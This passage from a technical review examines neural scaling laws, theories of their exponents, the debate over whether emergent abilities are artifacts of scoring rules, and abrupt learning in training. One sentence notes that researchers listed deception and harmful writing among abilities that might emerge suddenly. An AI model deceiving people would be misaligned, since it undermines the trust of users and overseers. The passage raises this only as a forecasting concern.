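The Chinchilla paper was also internally inconsistent. It estimated the best split in three ways, and two of them agreed. The third fitted the formula above and gave $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, which implies that parameters should grow only as $C^{0.45}$. Besiroglu and colleagues later removed the discrepancy by correcting the fitting procedure and using unrounded values. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses 0.283 for $\beta$ because it matches the published results better than 0.28, and at 1.4 trillion tokens that rounding changes the data term by about 9 per cent.

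This dispute is settled, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the revised guidance is robust. The popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter is less general. It minimises loss for a given training budget, but a company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) also finds that studies disagree about the best ratio, and that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change the estimate.

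### Why the irreducible loss matters

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the whole loss as a power of compute, with no constant $E$, and got an exponent of 0.057. The Chinchilla results give an exponent of 0.178 for the loss above $E$. Halving the loss above $E$ at that exponent takes about 49 times the compute, while halving the whole loss at 0.057 would take about 190,000 times.

A power law appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and its slope gives the exponent. If the reducible part of the loss falls as $C^{-0.178}$, the slope for the whole loss is

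$$-0.178\times\frac{L-E}{L}.$$

When a third of the loss is reducible, the apparent exponent is 0.059, close to Kaplan's figure. At Chinchilla's scale, only about 8 per cent of the loss is reducible, and the apparent exponent drops to 0.014. The line should therefore bend, and the exponent from a straight-line fit depends on the range of models trained. Pearce and Song attribute Kaplan's low estimate partly to the missing constant, along with how Kaplan counted parameters and the small size of the models.

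Barkeshli and colleagues checked this on six Pythia language models. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent for parameters by almost a factor of two and raised the squared error of the fit nearly tenfold.

Nobody can observe $E$, so researchers have to infer it from the same curve as the exponents, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that their fits changed noticeably with the range of data they used. They also doubt that one pair of exponents describes every model. When they fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and the squared error was about a sixth of that from the single formula. Some improvement was inevitable because the separate fits use many more constants, but a small neural network fitted to the same points also predicted held-out points with nearly half the formula's error. The scaling law is therefore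 a good approximation but probably not exact, which limits how precisely any theory can match its exponents.

### Explanations from the structure of data

Most theories trace the power law to some regularity in the data. Sharma and Kaplan assume that realistic inputs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Photographs of one face, for instance, vary with only a few things, such as pose and lighting. A network with $N$ parameters can divide a $d$-dimensional surface into roughly $N$ patches, each with a width proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, and fit a flat approximation within each patch. The error of a flat approximation grows as the square of the patch width, so the squared error grows as its fourth power:

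$$L\propto\left(N^{-1/d}\right)^4=N^{-4/d}.$$

This theory predicts a specific exponent once $d$ is measured, and the prediction holds for some networks. But Liu and Tegmark found in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* that it fails for the function $y=x^2$. The function has one input, so the exponent should be 4, but they measured 1. Wider networks contained more subnetworks that could do the task, and averaging $k$ subnetworks with independent errors reduces the squared error only in proportion to $1/k$. It is also unclear how to apply the theory to text, because tokens are discrete and don't obviously lie on a surface.

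Michaud and colleagues assume instead that a model has to learn many separate skills and learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the $k$-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1+a}$. Once the model has learned the first $K$ skills, the loss from the remaining ones is roughly proportional to $1/K^a$. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, $K$ is proportional to $N$ and the parameter exponent is $a$. The model may acquire each skill suddenly, but with enough skills the total loss still falls smoothly.

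The same assumption also relates the two exponents. A model can learn a skill only if the skill comes up often enough in training, so $D$ tokens are enough to learn about $D^{1/(1+a)}$ skills, and the data exponent is $a/(1+a)$. For a parameter exponent of $a = 0.34$ this gives 0.25, not far from Chinchilla's original 0.28. The refitted data exponent of 0.37 is a worse match, since the theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. Dropping the assumption that every skill takes the same number of parameters could reconcile the theory with the refitted value, but the theory would then no longer predict this relation.

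The two ideas may be limiting cases of one theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* models data with percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. In one regime the data split into many subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, and in another a single surface dominates.

Linear regression gives the cleanest derivations. If the variance of the inputs falls as a power law across directions, theorists can prove that the test loss also follows a power law and calculate its exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that these models use fixed features and squared error, so they differ greatly from a transformer, which learns its features and predicts tokens. Applying the result to a language model would also require knowing which directions matter in text.

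### Explanations from the network itself

Other theories derive the exponents from how networks represent and process information, with little dependence on the data. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* combines three of these theories, which concern model width, model depth and training length.

A transformer's width $m$ is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. At most $m$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $m$ dimensions, but language has far more than $m$ features worth representing. Models therefore store features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. The squared overlap between two random directions averages $1/m$. If this interference limits the model, the resulting loss should fall as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

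Measurements suggest that many layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out, which makes the overall error fall as $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the depth, or number of layers. If each layer instead made one step of a smooth computation, the error would fall as $1/\ell^3$.

The argument about training time concerns the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. When the right predictions are confident ones, the gradient shrinks quickly as the model approaches them, and the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the fourth power of the reducible loss, so each halving of that loss makes further progress 16 times slower.

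Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, turn these results into a scaling law. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. If its width and depth grow in proportion, both are proportional to $N^{1/3}$, so the loss from each falls as $N^{-1/3}$. When a model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, and

$$L=L_0+\frac{c_N}{N^{1/3}}+\frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}},$$

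where $L_0$ is the irreducible loss. At the best split, the reducible loss then falls as $C^{-1/6}$. All three exponents are close to the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.347, 0.367 and 0.178. Liu and Gore argue that the data and the architecture change only the coefficients, such as $c_N$ and $c_D$, and that researchers should study those.

The formula also explains why a model's shape matters little. Using coefficients fitted to the Chinchilla data, Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, but any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent.

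The agreement with Chinchilla is impressive for such simple arguments, but it is a weak test of prediction because Hoffmann and colleagues had published their exponents years earlier. Liu and Gore mostly fix the exponents in advance and show that the resulting curves fit, after excluding points where they judge training was too short. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The support for width and depth is weaker, since they concede that the Pythia models cover too small a range to be conclusive, and width and depth always grow together in Farseer, another family they use, so nobody can separate their effects.

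### Predicting the exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to calculating an exponent before measuring the loss curve. It starts from the observation that distant words help only slightly with prediction, so a model needs a lot of data to learn to use them.

Cagnetta and colleagues base their theory on two measurements of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance $n$ between them grows. They count how often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ places apart, compare this with what chance would give, and take the strongest pattern in the resulting table. Its strength falls roughly as $n^{-\beta_c}$. (They call this exponent $\beta$; the subscript here distinguishes it from the scaling law's $\beta$.) The second is how much a longer context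 reduces uncertainty about the next token. If $H_n$ is the uncertainty given the previous $n$ tokens, and $H_\infty$ is its value for unlimited context, then $H_n-H_\infty$ falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$.

The derivation has three steps.

1. In a sample of $D$ tokens, random variation in the pair counts is proportional to $1/\sqrt D$. A model can detect the correlation at distance $n$ only if it is larger than this, so $n^{-\beta_c}$ must exceed $D^{-1/2}$.
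2. The longest usable distance is therefore $n^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta_c)}$.
3. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining reducible loss is $H_{n^*}-H_\infty$, which is proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$. Substituting for $n^*$ gives

$$L-H_\infty\propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta_c)}.$$

More data thus lowers the loss mainly by letting the model use text from further back. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories (simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). The last column gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the reducible loss, calculated as 2^(1/exponent).

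| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta_c$ | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185 | about 42 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.265 / (2 × 0.94) ≈ 0.141 | about 136 times |

Small errors in the exponent greatly change the last column. The standard error is 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.025 for WikiText, so the factor for WikiText could plausibly be between 65 and 390.

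They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from each dataset. The slopes of the loss curves agreed with the predictions without any constant being adjusted to fit. On WikiText, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range however many of the eight usable points they included. On TinyStories, it overlapped for up to ten of the first twelve points.

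A stricter test used the loss at each context length separately. A model given 4 previous tokens stops improving after relatively little data, while one given 30 keeps improving with much more data. According to the theory, these curves should have the same shape once the amount of data is divided by $n^{2\beta_c}$ and the loss is multiplied by $n^\gamma$. They fell onto a single curve for both texts, and the match generally got worse when the researchers moved $\gamma$ or $\beta_c$ outside its plausible range. The exception was the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched better with $\beta_c$ between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

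The assumption in step 3 also needs checking, because a model could detect a correlation long before it learned to use it well. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the error from using detected correlations poorly shrank faster than the overall loss, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features.

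The prediction requires less information than the loss curve but more than the text alone. There are too many possible 20-token contexts to count, so the researchers estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of a model trained on the largest available dataset. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. But finding the exponent for a new dataset would still require training one good model on it. In WikiText, correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. The researchers chose the first rate because it covers the distances their models could use.

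The tests are small by the standards of current language models. Even with the most data, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. The theory also covers only training limited by data, so it does not predict the parameter exponent $\alpha$ or the best way to divide compute between model size and data.

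Another reason for caution is that the theory describes only the loss above $H_\infty$, while the single-curve test rescales the whole loss and so treats $H_\infty$ as negligible over this range. If it is not negligible, the exponent for the reducible loss will be larger than the measured slope, for the same reason that Kaplan's exponent was too low. This may partly explain why 0.141 and 0.185 are so far below the 0.28 to 0.37 found for Chinchilla.

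### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling of the loss requires a power law in the data. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking along it, choosing a link at random at each point. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. All points in such a network have a similar number of links, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so the sequences contain no power law for a model to learn.

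The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves with the same number of constants had about 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data.

A power law in data is easy to explain here. The task amounts to learning a table of probabilities, and the obvious method is to count how often each point follows every other point. The variance of an estimated probability is proportional to $1/D$, and so is the extra loss, which gives an exponent of 1. The transformers improved more slowly than this, with an exponent of 0.75. The paper doesn't explain why, and it doesn't explain the power law in parameters either. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that good solutions become easier to reach as a model grows, or that power laws develop inside the network during training.

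They then made the sequences gradually more like language, using the same kind of two-layer transformer throughout. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it. The intermediate texts came from small transformers trained on web pages.

| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with no power laws | 1.03 | 0.75 |
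| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Changing the data changes the exponents, at least in small models. Most of the fall in the parameter exponent comes between bigrams and the one-layer text, where predictions start to depend on more than one previous token. The training method also matters. The models in the table used µP, which adjusts starting weights and step sizes to a network's width. With the standard method, a longer context and larger batches, the parameter exponent on real text was 0.35.

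### Do these results conflict?

The random walks disprove the claim that power laws in loss always come from power laws in data, but Cagnetta and colleagues need only the weaker claim that, in natural text, the slow decay of correlations sets the exponent.

The two experiments probably involve different sources of error. In a random walk, the current point contains everything relevant to the next step, so earlier points don't help and all the reducible loss comes from poorly estimated probabilities. Text has this kind of error too, but Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it shrinks too fast to matter. When two errors add, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates. With 1,000 times the data, an error proportional to $D^{-0.75}$ shrinks by a factor of 178, while one proportional to $D^{-0.185}$ shrinks by only 3.6. Long-range correlations could therefore control the loss on text even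 though power laws also arise without them.

Cagnetta's theory is harder to reconcile with Liu and Gore's, because it makes the data exponent depend on the text, while theirs fixes it at one third. Liu and Gore suggest that each theory holds at a different stage of training. Early on, the model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and the data determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become confident, and the softmax determines it. This would also be consistent with the large exponents in the random-walk experiments, since a model can never predict the next step of a walk with confidence.

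The two theories also apply to different experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the best loss obtainable from a limited amount of text with unlimited compute. Liu and Gore describe how loss falls during a single pass over fresh text. But a single pass can't do better than the best possible use of the same tokens. If the best obtainable reducible loss fell only as $D^{-0.185}$ at every scale, the loss from a single pass could not keep falling as $D^{-1/3}$ on the same text. Either the loss on limited data falls faster at larger scales, or the fits with an exponent of one third hold only over a limited range. Nobody has measured both on one large corpus, so we don't yet know which.

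### Verdict

The scaling law is well established as a description of how loss falls with scale. The dispute over how to divide compute between model size and training data is settled, because researchers can reproduce most of the disagreement by changing how they count parameters and tune training.

The origin of the power law is contested. Deriving a power law is weak evidence for a theory, because several incompatible sets of assumptions lead to one. The theories can be distinguished only by their exponents. Interventions show that the data affect the exponents of small models, which counts against a universal value unless those models had not yet reached the stage where Liu and Gore expect it. Barkeshli and colleagues add that small models often do badly because they are hard to train, not because they are unable to represent the solution. In principle, a perfect optimiser for each size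 could remove the power law in parameters.

Cagnetta and colleagues have the best result on the prediction test, but it covers only two small datasets and one of the two exponents. No theory has yet passed the test of use by predicting an exponent for a large model before its developers measured it. Simon and colleagues, who cite Cagnetta's work as progress, concluded in April 2026 that "no framework can robustly predict the observed exponents *a priori*" in realistic settings. They also said that the exponents do not look like simple fractions, whereas Liu and Gore hold that they are one third and one sixth. Until a theory can reliably predict the exponents, developers must keep measuring them by training models, and anyone forecasting the loss of a much larger model has to assume that the same power law continues. Even an accurate forecast gives only the average loss, which is a poor guide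 to a model's performance on any particular task.

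## How scoring rules can make steady progress look sudden

A language model's average loss can be a poor guide to its performance on a single task, as the arithmetic scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 show. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, pointed out the jump between the last two. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare such cases to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

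### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It calls an ability emergent if models below some threshold of scale lack it and larger models have it, and it concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities.

Their main examples came from five model families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, the broad exam mentioned earlier, the 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher scored around 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 per cent.

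The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute and no major change of architecture, so extrapolating from the earlier flat scores would have given the wrong prediction.

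Sudden jumps in ability worried people who forecast capabilities, because tests on small models would give no warning of what a larger one could do. Ganguli and colleagues noted that their examples were fairly harmless but dangerous abilities might appear the same way. Wei and colleagues listed deception and the writing of harmful content among the possibilities.

The thresholds vary between models, however. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. PaLM's better training data may be one reason.

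### How a scoring rule creates a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation, that the models improve steadily and the scoring rule makes the improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer has $k$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right, which happens with probability $p^k$. The average number of wrong tokens is $k(1-p)$. For a 20-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

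| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The first step in the table halves the number of errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. A model with 80 per cent accuracy per token looks incapable of the task, although it gets most of each answer right.

To connect this to scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, $-\ln p$, follows a power law $(c/N)^\alpha$ in the number of parameters $N$, where $c$ is a constant. The exact-match score is then

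$$p^k=\exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

With model size on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts this curve towards larger models without changing its shape. With $\alpha=0.35$, close to the exponent for average loss, a 20-token answer needs about 5,000 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same score. Models that already do well on single tokens can therefore all lie in the flat part of the curve near zero for long answers.

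Multiple-choice scoring distorts progress differently, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one, no matter how much that option's probability has already risen.

Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A test with 100 questions cannot record a score between 0 and 1 per cent, and a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on it.

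### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sharp rise became gradual when they rescored the same answers by token edit distance instead of exact match. Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. When they returned to exact match but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^k$ implies.

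The second test surveyed BIG-Bench. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and two of these, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases that Wei had labelled by hand. Rescoring some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, removed the jumps.

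For the third test, they created sudden jumps in performance where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with image classifiers by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

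The survey is the weakest of the three. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the survey's automatic criterion for emergence was too strict. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get an emergence score of 8.5, well below the cutoff of 100. The hand-labelled cases don't depend on that cutoff, but the 92 per cent figure partly reflects how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics.

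*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separately supports the point about small test sets. The team sampled answers to each question until one passed, up to about 100,000 times. This let them detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and the rates rose steadily with model size. One of their tasks, guessing a film from emojis, was a standard example of emergence.

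### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

The scoring rule accounts for the near-zero addition scores of the small GPT-3 models, but GPT-3 also seems to have improved at addition much faster than it improved at text in general. Exact-match scores were under 1 per cent for the small models, 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If every answer had three digits, each right or wrong independently, the per-digit accuracies would be under 22 per cent, about 43 per cent and about 93 per cent. Per-digit scoring would therefore have shown progress earlier, but the last step would still be large. In the formula above, the rise from 8 to 80 per cent requires $\alpha$ to be about 0.93, compared with roughly 0.35 for average loss.

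Changing the metric also doesn't change what people need from a model. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. Edit distance can also be a poor measure of arithmetic error. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model answers 2724 instead of 9724, which is one edit from the right answer but off by 7,000.

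In many useful tasks, as in the 20-token answer, one wrong step spoils the result. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares such tasks to jumping a hurdle. An athlete's jump height improves gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The post adds that we may not know the steps of a complex task until a model has solved it, so there may be no measure that improves smoothly to track beforehand.

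Schaeffer and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that anyone who prefers a sharp metric should use enough test data to measure low scores. They also say that language models may have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

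A second objection is that a smooth metric is easy to find once a large model has succeeded, but a forecaster needs to know beforehand which metric to follow and what value corresponds to success. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it predicted the sharp one, but had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Hu and colleagues later supplied some by using smaller models to predict the code-writing score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with an error of 0.05 per cent. Their method measures the sharp score itself more finely, so it needs no substitute metric. But it doesn't work where guessing can succeed, as in multiple-choice tests, and some tasks improved faster than their formula allowed.

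*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports forecasts for four tasks, made by fine-tuning smaller models. On MMLU, the forecasts worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute as the smaller ones. The limit was 3.9 times for school mathematics problems and only 1.9 times for a test of common sense. The largest GPT-3 model used nearly 14 times as much training compute as the second largest, so even a forecast with the MMLU range would not have reached from one to the other.

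Jumps that persist under a different metric are the hardest to explain by the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their original paper and measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved with scale even while the scores stayed near chance, which supports Schaeffer's view. But on three tasks that required written answers, the loss also fell more steeply once the scores began to rise sharply. Wei later singled out transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the change in slope was large and would have been hard to predict.

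Scores also jumped on some tasks under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts matching runs of words. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer, because BLEU is itself a sharp metric. Its usual form requires matching runs of four words, so even a perfect three-word answer scores zero. This answer doesn't explain the bends in the loss, which has no such threshold.

Later studies found more exceptions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the trend in Brier scores on two exams still changed sharply. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the probability of the right token jumped within single training runs, at times that varied with the random seed. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues studied models trained on a mixture of web text and synthetic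 biographies. As model size or the share of biographies increased, the models went abruptly from learning almost none of the biographical facts to learning them, and the change also appeared in the loss.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical counterexample, a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents it as evidence that emergence is not a mirage. The result shows that size can limit what a model can compute. But the problem is artificial, and a limit on full solutions doesn't rule out gradual progress on partial ones.

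### Discontinuous, steep or unpredictable

People who disagree about emergence are often arguing about different claims. One is that ability jumps from one level to another with nothing in between. Another is that ability rises steeply, so that a modest increase in scale brings a large gain. The third is that nobody could have predicted the rise from smaller models.

There is little evidence that performance jumps discontinuously with model size, and published curves include too few sizes to provide much. Gopher's MMLU score jumped between 7 and 280 billion parameters, with no model in between, and any rising curve looks like a jump when the points are 40 times apart. Where researchers measured low scores more finely, they usually found gradual progress. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang, who compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition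 on any of them. But pooling models with different thresholds would smooth out the jumps of individual families, which weakens that result. Wei accepts that a dense enough range of model sizes might show smooth improvement.

There is good evidence for steep gains. GPT-3's gain of 72 percentage points between two model sizes was a real improvement for anyone who needed correct sums. Schaeffer's work shows that the scoring rule can produce much of the steepness. But a continuous metric doesn't guarantee a straight line, because it can still stay nearly flat before it rises, as the bends in the loss show.

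The evidence on whether sudden rises can be predicted is mixed. Extrapolating from near-zero scores fails, as Word in Context showed, but finer measurement and fine-tuning have both predicted some rises in advance, for a few tasks and over limited ranges of scale. Forecasters also have to know which task to measure, and a steep, smooth curve can still surprise anyone who wasn't measuring it.

### Verdict

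The metric explanation passes the derivation test because the jump follows from a short formula. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula wrongly assumes errors are independent, but it still reproduces the general shape of the curves. The explanation does best on the intervention test, because rescoring the same answers with a different metric removed jumps in GPT-3 and LaMDA, and a similar change created jumps in image models.

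The explanation correctly predicted that small models would have low but measurable accuracy and that accuracy would fall as answers got longer. Berti and colleagues fairly object that Schaeffer's comparison with the formula was only qualitative. The explanation holds in models people have used, although Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla.

Researchers therefore accept that scoring rules and small test sets can make steady progress look sudden, and these effects account for many published curves. They are only partly settled as an explanation of emergent abilities in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers still disagree about how many of the remaining jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms, and test scores alone cannot resolve this.

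## Abilities that are acquired abruptly

Researchers can look for sudden changes in the model itself by following a single training run closely, or by repeating a run with many random seeds and comparing the results. Both methods have found jumps that remain when the metric is continuous, so the choice of metric cannot explain them all.

### Learning a hidden parity

The clearest case is learning parity. Each input is a string of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product, or parity, of $k$ of them. The network is given only inputs and answers, and must learn which $k$ positions matter. If $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Finding two of the three correct positions gives no advantage, because the product of their values matches the answer exactly half the time.

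In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on this problem. For most of the run, the error stayed near 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, and then it fell abruptly. Unlike in grokking, the training loss was also flat until then.

The gradient weakly favours the hidden positions from the first step of training, so the network does not find them by random search. In one example, the input has 51 bits with two hidden positions, and the network is a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. If the loss is minus the answer times the output, the average gradient has a size of 0.056 for each of the two relevant weights and 0.001 for each of the other 49. With four hidden positions, these sizes fall to 0.001 and 0.00007. Small batches add noise much larger than this signal, so the signal has to accumulate over many steps.

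As the relevant weights grow, the signal gets stronger. This is easiest to follow in a simplified network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums together, one for each hidden position. The gradient on each relevant weight is then the product of the other relevant weights. If they all equal $w$,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^{k-1},\qquad\text{so for } k=3,\quad w(t)=\frac{w_0}{1-w_0t}.$$

Starting from $w_0=0.01$, the weights reach 0.02 at time 50, 0.1 at time 90 and 1 at time 99. The output's correlation with the answer depends on $w^3$, so at time 90 it is only a thousandth of its value at time 99. Barak and colleagues prove that a network of this kind has an error of at least 49 per cent for most of its training. In their experiments, a measure of how far the weights had moved from their starting values rose during the plateau, which a random search would not explain.

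### Learning where to attend

Attention can produce the same kind of plateau. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which only one of $T$ tokens determines the answer. Each token is a list of $d$ numbers. The model has to learn which token to attend to and how to turn it into the answer. At first it attends to all tokens equally, so the relevant one has a weight of only $1/T$.

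Let $w$ be the model's progress on computing the answer and $a$ the extra attention score of the relevant token. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

At the start $a$ has no reason to grow, because attending to the right token is useless until the model can do something with it. Once $w$ has grown a little, $a$ starts to rise, which makes $w$ grow faster in turn. The time needed to remove a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the loss is about

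$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d\right),$$

so doubling the length of the sequence slightly more than doubles the plateau.

Simulations of this simple model matched the formula closely. In a standard two-layer transformer, longer sequences and larger inputs also lengthened the plateau, but the exponents were different and Zucchet and colleagues had to fit them. They also tested a recall task that transformers solve with an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs to search through made learning take about 4.8 times as long. Repeating the relevant item within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, but with too much repetition the model learned shortcuts that failed on new data.

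In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that the right attention pattern can begin to form before the loss drops. Biasing attention towards or away from that pattern during training changed the length of the plateau.

### The same model with different seeds

If learning an ability depends on a weak signal that has to build up, small differences at the start could determine whether a model learns it before training ends. Most scaling studies cannot detect this because they train one model of each size, whereas Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

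The experiments tested small transformers on sequences longer than those in training, using two tasks. The first was counting from one number to another, with training sequences of up to 30 items, test sequences of 60 and 250 seeds per model size. The second was addition with the digits in reverse order, with training lengths of up to 35, a test length of 40 and 200 seeds per model size. The experiments varied width and depth separately, with 1 to 12 layers for addition.

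On addition, the runs at many model sizes split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. Larger models succeeded more often. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually.

The odds of success rose suddenly from zero when the models reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed at these sizes, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

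Larger models can also be less likely to acquire an ability. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as models got wider, because fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths. The accuracy of the successful runs kept improving with width.

Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in two language tasks. For the first, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU. They ran each main setting with 80 seeds.

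| Model | Share of MMLU data | MMLU accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or more |

The second task was turning statements into questions. Small transformers were trained on examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the simpler rule.

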